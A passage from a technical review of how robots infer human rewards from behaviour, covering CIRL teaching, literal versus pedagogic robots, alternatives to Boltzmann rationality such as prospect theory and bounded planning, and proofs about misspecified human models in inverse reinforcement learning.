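| Ignores, Boltzmann | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Averaged over the four robots, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human acted as CIRL predicts, whether or not she made mistakes. When she ignored the robot's need to learn, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was Boltzmann-rational. Her behaviour mattered much more than the robot's assumptions about it. A larger simulation, which included humans who made random mistakes and humans biased towards waiting, gave similar results.

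These humans were all simulated, so the results show that teaching helps but don't show that people teach. To study real people, Malik and colleagues ran what they call a very preliminary pilot, in which 12 participants cooked with two virtual robots. They told the participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other was an "observer" that didn't.

The CIRL robot was only marginally more successful than the other robot overall (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, though the labels may have influenced them. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one said she had always chosen ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes fastest. This suggests that some people teach even when told that the robot doesn't expect it.

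### Showing and doing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it. In their example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ.

If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, slightly more than the 1.00 from one of each. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a human who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

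In *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues build a model of such teaching on Bayesian IRL. Someone who is just doing the task follows the Boltzmann model with Q*, and an observer who sees her trajectory ξ gives each reward function R a posterior probability P_observe(R|ξ). Someone who is showing the task favours trajectories that would lead this observer to the right reward:

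P_show(ξ|R) ∝ P_observe(R|ξ)^k

The exponent k sets how strongly she favours informative trajectories. At k = 0, she chooses at random.

In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a person teaches a robot whether it may walk on the grass. A person who is just walking somewhere chooses grass or pavement with equal probability if grass is allowed, and always chooses pavement if it is forbidden. An observer who starts with even odds gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3 after seeing her on the pavement, and 1 after seeing her on the grass. A person who is trying to show that grass is allowed chooses each surface with probability proportional to the observer's resulting probability of "allowed", raised to the power k. She therefore walks on the grass with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 when k = 1, and 0.96 when k = 3.

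Ho and colleagues tested whether people take more informative paths when they are showing someone a goal. In their first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved to one of three goals on a grid. Half just had to reach the goal, and the other half had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the people showing a partner took the more informative path on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others (p < 0.001).

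Their second experiment, with another 60 people, used coloured tiles that were either safe or took away points. People showing the task walked over more kinds of safe tile and sometimes went in loops. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing it. The showing model described them better than the Boltzmann model did, even when the researchers allowed the Boltzmann model to assume more random behaviour. A robot that estimates β from such loops could therefore mistake teaching for carelessness.

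A standard IRL program, which did not account for teaching, learned the true rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a standard IRL robot also learned better from demonstrations chosen to inform it. This worked best when the robot's model included a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. With a very low β, which means a lot of noise, the robot can learn little from her actions. When β is very high, many different rewards lead to the same predicted path, so she cannot signal which one is correct.

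### Mistaking one for the other

If a robot expects to be taught and sees someone on the pavement, it concludes that she would probably have used the grass if that were allowed. For k = 3, it assigns a probability of only 0.03 to walking on the grass being allowed. If she was just walking to work, that probability should be 1/3, so the robot has inferred a prohibition from very little evidence. The opposite mistake is milder. If she was teaching and the robot assumes she wasn't, its estimate stays at 1/3 and it misses most of what she was telling it.

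Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players have the same payoff, expecting a teacher and getting a doer is never better than the reverse. They call a robot literal if it assumes that the person is just doing the task, and pedagogic if it assumes that she is teaching a literal robot. The proof compares pairs in three steps:

- With a teacher, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because its behaviour is the best response to a teacher.
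- With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a doer, because teaching is meant to improve on doing.
- With a doer, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because its behaviour is the best response to a doer.

The literal robot therefore does at least as well with a teacher as with a doer, and with a doer it does at least as well as the pedagogic robot.

They then tested both robots on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot used a model that researchers had already tuned to these people's behaviour.

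Part of the explanation may be that people differ. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the showing group. In simulations with this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. A drop of that size would still have left the pedagogic robot more accurate than the literal one, so people must also depart from the teaching model in other ways.

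Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better prediction can even make inference worse. One model makes the recorded behaviour four times as probable as another does, but gives the true rewards a joint probability of 0.125, while the other gives them 0.148. (The paper has a wrong exponent in the second number, but its conclusion holds once this is corrected.) Inferring a reward depends on how much more probable an action is under one reward than under another, and a model can get this ratio wrong while predicting most actions well.

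Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic robot on different grounds. They consider a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. The person wants either a shape that needs both remaining blocks at the side, or one that needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.2, and she puts her block at the side. That is the only good move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. Even if the literal robot assumes that she never makes mistakes, its probability for the first shape rises only to

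0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2) = 1/3

so it puts its block on top and builds the second shape. If she wants the first shape, nothing she can do with her block will prevent this. Raising β doesn't help either, because she has no reason to prefer one equally good move to the other.

The pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put her block on top, because even a literal robot would have understood that. So it takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. If both players are fully rational, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution for any game in which each goal has its own signals and sending them carries no penalty. The computation is fast enough for a working robot, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it only in calculations, without human participants.

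Their example also shows what the pedagogic robot risks. If 20% of people really want the first shape, the pair builds the right one this often:

| | Person who teaches | Person who ignores the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

The pedagogic robot fails with people who want the second shape and happen to put their block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it still leaves people more in control, because everyone has a move that produces the shape they want. That seems a good reason to prefer it for someone who uses the same robot every day and can learn its conventions. For a stranger who doesn't know that the robot reads meaning into their choices, the literal robot looks safer.

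## How well does the model predict real people?

People often infer each other's goals from actions, much as the robot does. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that human observers treat an action as part of a plan and use Bayesian inference to infer the goal behind it. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) tested several such models in two experiments on how people infer goals, both during an action and afterwards.

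These experiments test a theory of the observer. Suppose an observer sees the walker turn left at the junction and, like the robot, is about 88% confident that she wants door A. The observer then reasons as the robot does, but the walker may still choose her turns in a different way than the model assumes. To test the model of the walker, researchers have to record what people do and compare it with the predicted probabilities.

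The trajectory model predicted the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers fairly well, matching 79% of the average route. But those drivers knew their city, and Ziebart and colleagues had fitted the reward weights to other trips in the same records. The model looks worse when researchers fix the reward in advance and check single actions.

### Mistakes that repeat

The commuter described earlier, who keeps taking route A although route B is shorter, has a habit that the plain model can't learn. Once her rewards and β are known, its prediction for step t is

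P(a_t | s₁, a₁, …, s_t) = P(a_t | s_t)

The Boltzmann-rational model ignores everything before the current state s_t when it predicts an action. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that real people tend to do the same thing when they return to the same state, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited computing power. People therefore repeat their mistakes, which Laidlaw and Dragan call systematic suboptimality.

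Their replacement, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential to whole policies. The person draws a policy π once, with probability

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

and then keeps to it. J(π) is the policy's expected total discounted reward. Good policies are still more probable than bad ones, but each action is now evidence about the policy behind it, and Bayes' rule carries that evidence forward:

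P(a_t | past) = Σ_π π(a_t|s_t) P(π | past)

(With infinitely many policies, the sum becomes an integral.)

Suppose the commuter follows one of two policies, taking either route B on 90% of days or route A on 90% of days. If β = 1 and the route B policy has an expected return 2 higher, the robot initially gives the route A policy a probability of 0.119 and predicts route A on the first day with probability 0.195. If she takes route A that day, the prediction for the second day rises to 0.539. After four days of route A, it is 0.899. A plain Boltzmann model that also started at 0.195 would still predict 0.195 on the fifth day.

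### Approximating the distribution

A policy gives action probabilities for every state, so a computer can't list all the policies for a realistic task. Laidlaw and Dragan instead train a neural network that takes the current state and a vector z of random numbers and outputs action probabilities. Each z gives one complete policy. In their main experiments, z has 1,000 components.

Training adjusts the network to maximise

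E[βJ(π)] + H

where H is the entropy of the distribution over policies. The first term favours policies that earn a lot. The second favours variety, and without it the network could settle on the single best policy for every z. Reinforcement learning takes care of the first term, but H is too hard to compute in so many dimensions. A second network therefore learns to tell the generated policies apart from policies drawn from a fixed starting distribution, and its scores give an estimate of H, up to a constant.

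The starting distribution has its own parameter, α. At α = 1, it makes every mixture of actions in a state equally likely. At 0.2, the value that Laidlaw and Dragan mostly used, a typical policy does nearly the same thing each time it reaches a given state. The new model therefore uses β for how far a person falls short of the best policy and α for how inconsistent she is, whereas the plain model uses β for both.

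Once the person starts to act, the robot must estimate which values of z fit her. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods. One keeps a separate normal distribution for each component of z and adjusts it after every action, but this is slow and ignores dependencies between components. The other samples 50,000 policies, runs each one through a simulated game, and trains a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) to predict the next action from the game so far. In Laidlaw and Dragan's published code, neither the policy distribution nor the transformer learns from human data.

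The first test used simulated walkers who carried apples from a tree to a basket, past an obstacle. Each walker had a preferred side for passing the obstacle and took it between 50% and 100% of the time. The new model predicted the consistent walkers much better than the plain model did, as expected. It also did better on walkers who picked a side at random every time, because they never turned back halfway and the plain model always gave some probability to their doing so.

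### Three kitchens in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested models on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. The games lasted about three minutes each and took place in three different kitchens. At every step, a model had to predict which of six actions a player would take, given everything she had done so far in that game.

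The main measure was cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the player took. Lower scores are better. A model that gives all six actions equal probability scores log 6, or about 1.79.

Neither the plain Boltzmann model nor a policy trained to play optimally did better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution with the transformer came close to behaviour cloning, even though only the cloned model had learned from a separate set of human games. The policy distribution did worse with the slower updating method.

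A model can score no better than random on cross-entropy and still pick the correct action more often than chance, because cross-entropy heavily penalises overconfidence. Suppose a model always gives one action a probability of 0.9 and the other five 0.02 each. If its most probable action is correct half the time, the model is right three times as often as chance, but its cross-entropy is 2.01, worse than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan also set β to 10, the lowest value at which the simulated cooks still earned much reward, rather than fitting it to the players. A lower β could have matched random guessing, since β = 0 is random guessing, but the simulated cooks would then hardly ever have delivered a soup. A robot that lowers β when its predictions fail, like the drone of Fisac and colleagues, would be less overconfident here, but it still wouldn't learn the player's habits.

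Pauses also complicate the comparison. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. The game runs at nearly seven steps per second, so a player who thinks for half a second stays put for about three steps. The plain model doesn't include thinking time, so it counts these pauses as errors.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested how much the pauses in the data affected their results. They built a version of their model, the policy distribution, that used no information about rewards and started from completely random policies. Over all actions, this version predicted about as well as behaviour cloning, mainly because it kept predicting "stay". When they removed the pauses, it predicted poorly. The plain Boltzmann model predicted better without the pauses, but still worse than both the policy distribution and behaviour cloning. The policy distribution was slightly less accurate than behaviour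 cloning on the remaining actions. Its advantage over the plain Boltzmann model therefore seems real, but smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

Laidlaw and Dragan also tested whether the reward function helps beyond what can be learned from watching the player. They trained a cloning model only on the game in progress, which is all the human data that the policy distribution uses, and it generally predicted worse. Knowing that the players want to deliver soup evidently helps when there are only three minutes of behaviour to learn from. But the policy distribution also requires the designer to write down the right reward function and run a long simulation for every new kitchen.

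Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners on each model of the player. They tested these partners with a program trained to imitate human players, citing earlier evidence that results with this program correlate well with results from real people. Partners trained on the policy distribution did better than those trained on the plain model in all three kitchens. Giving the partner a memory of the player's actions made little difference. The benefit may therefore have come from training with many kinds of player rather than from adapting to the current one, although Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with a memory are harder to train.

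### Choices that involve risk

Errors repeat partly because of habits and partly because people may agree on the wrong option. With two options, the softmax can never give the worse one a probability above one half, so a robot using the plain model can't predict that most people will choose it.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (*When Humans Aren't Optimal*, 2020) looked for suboptimal choices in decisions with uncertain outcomes. They asked 30 people online to imagine driving towards a yellow light in a rental car that is due back. Stopping meant a fine for returning the car late, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people stopped in every version of the question, even when the light would turn red only 5% of the time and accelerating was better on average. When one option was far better than the other, people chose it in 93% of trials, as a Boltzmann model with a reasonably high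 β would predict.

The alternative that they tested was cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. It distorts both rewards and probabilities before the softmax is applied to them. A reward R becomes

v(R) = R^a for gains, and −λ(−R)^b for losses

With a and b below 1, each additional dollar counts for less than the one before, and λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than gains. A probability p of a gain becomes

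w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1−p)^c)^(1/c)

and losses have a similar formula with their own exponent. At c = 0.61, for example, a 5% chance of a prize counts as about 13%.

In the second study, a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower always earns 20 points. An unstable one earns 105 if it stands but collapses 80% of the time, so it is worth 21 on average. At β = 1, the plain model predicts that 27% of people will build the stable tower. If rewards are raised to the power a = 0.8 and probabilities are left undistorted, the stable tower is worth 11.0 and the unstable one 0.2 × 41.4 = 8.3, and the prediction rises to 94%.

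In an online survey of 50 people, a large majority chose the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues measured the mismatch between predicted and actual shares by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower is better. Prospect theory scored −8.7 and the plain model −1.3. In the driving survey, prospect theory averaged −5.7 and the plain model −3.3, and the difference came entirely from cases where the light rarely turned red.

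These scores are biased toward prospect theory, which has six adjustable parameters, including the rationality coefficient, while the plain model has one. In the cup survey, the researchers fitted both models to the share of people who chose each tower, then scored them on the same share. A flexible model will match a single percentage almost perfectly even if its psychology is wrong. The reported p-values, all below 0.001, also appear to come from comparing 30 random draws of the fitted parameters, so they provide little evidence about whether new participants would behave the same way.

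In a fairer test, 17 people each played two maze games. Kwon and colleagues fitted the Boltzmann model and prospect theory to each person's choices in one game, then tested them on that person's choices in the other. Prospect theory explained the new choices significantly better (p < 0.05). Twelve people gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen chose a safe reward of about 0.9 over one of 1.6 that carried a 5% risk of losing 10, although the riskier option was worth more on average. Overweighting small probabilities can account for both choices, but no single value of β can.

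The prospect-theory model also improved teamwork between people and a robot. Ten people built towers with a real robot arm, and they chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot using the plain model often reached for the same cup as its partner. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished significantly faster and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants' preference for this robot was only marginally significant (p < 0.07). Each person had already done ten practice rounds, so a robot that simply predicted the tower that person usually built might have done as well.

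To use prospect theory, a robot needs to know the probabilities and rewards a person faces, and it needs enough data on her choices to fit the additional parameters. Kwon and colleagues warn that the model could overfit with too little data. Prospect theory seems most worthwhile when people face the same gamble repeatedly, as at a traffic light.

### Finding a way through Wikipedia

People also simplify their planning. Someone crossing a city might choose between walking and taking a taxi without considering a friend's bicycle, even if cycling would be fastest. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* models this by adding "options" to the ordinary actions. These are ready-made routines that run for several steps, such as going to a particular place. The modeled person applies the softmax to options and single actions together, using values that account for her later mistakes.

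The researchers tested the idea on thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The options were routines for reaching the pages that players visited most often, such as "United States" and "Europe". The researchers used half of the games to choose the number of options and the value of β, and the other half for testing. After a player's first few clicks, the program had to pick out her real target from a pair of pages, the other being a random page equally far from where she was.

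The test uses real behaviour, but it measures how well the program infers a player's target, not how well it predicts her next click. Guessing would be right half the time. The plain Boltzmann model was right 62% of the time on average, and the model with options 66%. The model with options did about as well as an earlier method that compares the text of the pages, but worse than the best method, which relied on features designed by hand.

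The model fitted best with about 150 options. The fitted β was only 0.4 for choosing between options, but 3 within each option. The researchers suggest that a typical player can navigate expertly to one or two hundred topics and knows the rest poorly. Without the options, changing β had almost no effect on how well the model fitted the games, so the plain model's poor fit wasn't simply due to assuming the wrong amount of noise.

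The researchers left out every game in which the player used the back button, since the model can't represent it. That probably removed many of the games in which players noticed a mistake. The method also needs enough recorded games to identify the popular pages, and a lot of computation. A path of 20 clicks can be divided into routines and single clicks in up to half a million ways, and the program must consider every division that the available routines allow.

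### Limits on how far people plan

Jacob and colleagues, who used a maze with two stars to show that the plain model ignores how hard a value is to find, replace the noise with a limit on computation. In their model, a person runs a search or reasoning procedure and stops after a certain number of steps, called her budget. The program infers the probability of each budget from her behaviour. This takes little extra computing if the procedure can stop at any point. For example, a search 20 steps deep passes through every shallower depth, so one run gives the predictions for all budgets up to 20.

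In simulated mazes, the budget model predicted 44% of actions correctly and a Boltzmann model 20%. However, the budget model had also generated those actions. On recordings of real people, the differences are much smaller:

| Task | How the researchers grouped the data | Comparison model | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour game | Players' skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour game | Difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
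| Chess | Player's rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Chess | Opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Chess | Time allowed | 43.61% | 44.15% |

In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a partner can pick it out. If two of the colours could be called purple, she may call hers blue to avoid confusion. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning about the partner. The budget model and a Boltzmann model with a fitted coefficient each predicted the speaker's colour from her words. The test set contained about 4,700 rounds, which gives each percentage a standard error of about half a point, so the budget model's 0.1-point lead in the first row is within sampling error. In the second row, the budget model did worse.

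In the chess test, the models predicted a player's next move. The budget was the number of steps in a search through possible continuations. The comparison model used the same kind of search but varied how strongly it favoured moves that people usually play. It was not a Boltzmann model, so the budget model's lead of 0.3 to 0.5 points doesn't show that it beats the softmax. Pure imitation, without any search, predicted 42.06% of moves.

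The budgets are more informative than the gains in accuracy. In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed not to reason about their partners at all, while the fitted Boltzmann coefficients showed no such clear pattern. Knowing a person's budget could also help a robot assist her. For example, if she can't see far enough ahead to find the better exit from a maze, a hint about the first turn may be enough.

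Gaining this knowledge requires a lot of data and a good guess about how people think. Jacob and colleagues used about six million chess moves to learn the value of positions and the moves people typically play. They used another 75,000 moves, labelled with ratings and time limits, to fit the budgets. A robot in a new building has no comparable data.

### The softmax as a baseline

Most of these alternatives keep the exponential. Prospect theory and the options model feed different values into the softmax, the maze version of the budget model does the same with the results of a short search, and the policy distribution applies the exponential to policies. The evidence from people therefore counts mainly against two other parts of the plain model: the assumption that people value their options correctly, and the assumption that their errors at different moments are independent. (The online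 experiment that Bobu and colleagues ran for LESS is an exception, because it tested how similar options change the odds.)

Recent work still starts from the plain softmax, but the softmax now predicts people less accurately than models that also learn from recordings of human behavior, such as the mix of planning and imitation in the 2025 Minecraft study.

It is hard to say how far the Boltzmann model trails its alternatives, because researchers often compare their models with a weak version of it. A fair comparison would fit β to people's choices and then score both models on choices that were not used to fit either one. The comparisons on the Wikipedia and colour games come close to this standard, and in them the alternatives beat the Boltzmann model by at most four percentage points.

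## How wrong can the inferred reward be if people choose differently?

When a robot learns rewards from a person's choices, errors in predicting those choices matter only to the extent that they lead to errors in the inferred reward. A model that predicts poorly does no harm if it still leads the robot to the right reward function. Conversely, in a small example by Milli and Dragan, the model that predicted better gave the true rewards less probability.

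### Two standards for a harmless error

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat an error as harmless if the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. They use two standards of equivalence:

- Under the weaker standard, the two reward functions have the same optimal policies. A robot that then acts optimally for the inferred reward also does the best thing for the person.
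- Under the stricter standard, the two reward functions rank all policies alike, including the bad ones. This matters if the robot may have to settle for second best.

Two reward functions provably rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and a positive scale factor. The first two are the ambiguities that remain even when the robot's model of the human is correct.

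Suppose the robot assumes that a person turns rewards into behaviour according to a model f, but she follows a different model g. The robot watches her until it knows her policy exactly, then picks a reward R_H that would produce the same policy under f, so that f(R_H) = g(R*), where R* is her true reward. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every such R_H is equivalent to R*. They also require that the robot would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that every policy g can produce is also possible under f.

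### What each model tolerates

| The robot assumes | It gets the best policies right if | It gets the whole ranking right if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | the assumption is true | never |
| Boltzmann rationality with Q* | every action has some probability and the best ones have the most | the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Soft Q-values | no simple condition | the person uses soft Q-values, with any β |

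The optimality model assumes that a person always chooses what is best for her, so when she doesn't, the error carries over into the inferred reward. Even if she always does, her choices show only which option she likes best, so the robot can't learn how she ranks the rest.

A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality gives the highest inferred Q-value to the action it has seen most often. If the most common action in every state is also the best one, the robot therefore finds the optimal policies, however badly its model predicts the other actions. For example, it finds the best route for the walker who slips half the time and then chooses an action uniformly at random, although it wrongly infers that the dead end is as good as going straight on.

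A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Under the stricter standard, this is the only error the Boltzmann model is robust to.

If the robot assumes the wrong version of the model, that alone can make the inferred reward fail even the weaker standard. In the earlier example with three routes, suppose β = 1 and route 3 is better than the others by 0.5. A walker who uses soft Q-values takes the step shared by routes 1 and 2 with probability 0.548, because that step keeps two routes open. A robot that assumes the walker uses Q* wrongly concludes that routes 1 and 2 are better than route 3.

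Real people can also violate the theorem's condition. In the cup-stacking study by Kwon and colleagues, most people built the stable tower although it was worth less on average, so a robot would infer that the stable tower was worth more. The theorem therefore applies to random errors with almost any distribution, but not to cases where most people make the same mistake.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

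Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. The same is true of any other model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping (for the discount factor) or S′-redistribution (for the transitions). The only exception is a wrong discount factor in an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate find the discounting result surprising because researchers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

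Suppose a person can have lunch in a canteen, which is worth 5 to her, or on a roof terrace, which is worth 8 but takes three steps longer to reach. With γ = 0.9, the terrace's discounted value is 5.83, so it is the better choice. But she acts as if γ were 0.85, which lowers that value to 4.91, and she picks the canteen 52% of the time. A robot that assumes γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and is given the canteen's value, infers that the terrace is worth 6.74. Discounted at γ = 0.9, that is 4.91, so the robot wrongly ranks the canteen as the better choice.

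The inference fails completely by the standard of equivalence, but in practice the robot's estimate is off by 1.26, and following it would lose her 0.83 out of a possible 5.83. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a yes-or-no standard can't capture this difference. They suggest measuring the distance between rewards instead, and expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies.

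### How small errors can do great damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe the reward function by a list of parameters, θ. The robot picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its human model. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the person's actions, where p is the true probability of the action and q is the probability that the model gave it.

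Their first result is that a tiny divergence between the robot's model and a person's actual choices can lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. If θ is close to 1, high numbers are worth the most to her, and if θ is close to 0, low ones are. The robot sees her pick one number very close to 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose θ is actually close to 0, and she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around the number she picked. The interval can be so narrow that she almost never picks from it. Given the true θ, the robot's model then predicts her choices almost perfectly, yet the reward it infers from that one pick is about as wrong as it can be.

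Hong and colleagues prove a general version for continuous actions. For any assumed model, any record of behaviour and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a human policy within that limit for which the squared reward error is more than half the largest possible. The limit applies in every state and for every θ. Each recorded action is also the most probable one under the human policy, so the result doesn't depend on the person having acted unusually by her own standards.

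However, the person would almost never produce the record of actions that misleads the robot. When actions are continuous, the probability density can peak so narrowly that she hardly ever chooses anything near the most probable action.

### When small errors stay small

The second result of Hong and colleagues averages over the records that the person would really produce. It states that

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

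where the divergence now counts only the true θ and the states that she visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c.

The robot picks the θ with the lowest average of −log q over the recorded actions. With plenty of data, the average at the true θ exceeds the lowest value that any model could reach by exactly the divergence. The average at the robot's choice can't be below that lowest value, so the average at the true θ exceeds it by at most the divergence. Because of log-concavity, the average rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the robot's choice. The squared distance between the robot's choice and the true θ is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

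For a choice between two options whose values differ by θ, with β = 1 and θ between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045. If the options are equally good but the person picks the first one 57% of the time instead of the predicted 50%, the divergence is about 0.01. The bound then allows an error in θ of up to 0.67, while the actual error is 0.28. A wider range for θ would make c smaller and the guarantee weaker, because choice probabilities barely change with θ when the options are very unequal.

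Log-concavity can also fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is the best choice if θ is low or high, but not if it is in between. Seeing someone move up then supports two separate ranges of θ, and a small error in the model could shift the robot's estimate from one range to the other.

They also bound the divergence itself for a person with the wrong discount factor, by

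2|A|R_max|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the discount factors that the robot assumes and the person uses. For the choice between canteen and terrace, this comes to about 107, while the actual divergence is about 0.1. The formula does show that the harm vanishes as the two discount factors approach each other, but it is far too loose to tell a designer how close they need to be.

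The two papers' results are compatible because they use different assumptions and standards for error. Skalse and Abate assume that the robot knows the whole policy, so a misleading record can't arise. They also ignore any reward error that leaves the best policies unchanged, which is why the Boltzmann model can tolerate a walker who slips half the time. Hong and colleagues would count the robot's error about the dead end, but they can classify the mistake about the terrace as small, while Skalse and Abate can only classify it as a failure.

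### Tests in grids and a landing game

Hong and colleagues first simulated biased people in three small grids. Each grid had a goal worth 3, a value the robot didn't know, and a closer stopping place worth 1. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others undervalued the future. In both cases, the reward error grew with the divergence but stayed small when the divergence was small.

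The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position from the player's actions. Ten people played, and most didn't allow properly for gravity, so they tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the robot models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in varying proportions. The more of the human policy a model contained, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

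This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The models moved in a straight line from a wrong description of the players to the correct one, and the robot had to infer only one number. In practice, researchers don't know the correct description, and a change meant to improve their model may make one kind of prediction better and another worse.

### Biases that reveal more than perfect choice

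Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a robot could learn from a biased person if it knew her bias. They created simulated people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time:

- Replacing the maximum with a softmax average gives Boltzmann rationality.
- Changing the transition probabilities gives people who misjudge their control over chance, or who are too optimistic or pessimistic.
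- Changing the rewards gives people who feel losses more strongly than gains.
- Replacing the sum of rewards with a maximum gives people who care mostly about the most intense moment.
- Changing the discounting gives three kinds of short-sighted people. One discounts too steeply, one looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, and one discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future.

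They tested these eight biases in 20 random environments with ten states each and 64 possible reward functions. They measured log loss, which is −log of the probability that the robot gave to the true reward after watching. With 30 recorded actions, every bias except the one about gains and losses had at least one strength at which the robot learned significantly more than it did from a perfectly rational person.

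Short-sighted planning, like Boltzmann errors, can make a person's reward easier to infer, because a perfectly rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot. The robot's log loss was 0.690 for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 1.383 for those who planned seven, hardly better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing.

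The comparison uses the most favourable strength of each bias, and many other strengths made the robot's inferences worse. It also assumes that the robot knows the bias exactly, which is never true with a real person. So the result mainly shows that bias doesn't necessarily make behaviour a poor source of information.

### The short-sighted walker

When Chan and colleagues made the robot assume Boltzmann rationality instead, it did much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior. In their example, a person walks in a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. She looks only four steps ahead, so she doesn't consider the reward at the top and heads for the bottom. The robot assumes that she considered both, so it concludes that the reward at the bottom can't be much smaller than the one at the top.

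In the choice between canteen and terrace, watching her can leave the robot with a worse estimate than not watching at all. Suppose the terrace is worth 8 to her, but she is now very short-sighted and acts as if γ were 0.5, so it counts for only 1 when she decides. The robot starts with a 50% probability that the terrace is worth 8 and a 50% probability that it is worth 2, and still assumes γ = 0.9 and β = 1. After seeing her choose the canteen five times in a row, it gives the true value, 8, a probability of 0.3%.

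A robot that knew her real discount factor would still give the true value a probability of 49% after the same five lunches. It would have learned almost nothing, because she goes to the canteen nearly every time whatever the terrace is worth. But it would correctly remain uncertain, and could ask her.

Knowing a bias only roughly may be enough to improve the inferred reward. In many of the tests by Chan and colleagues, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a robot that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, treating a walker with a fixed planning horizon as one who discounts too steeply, or the reverse.

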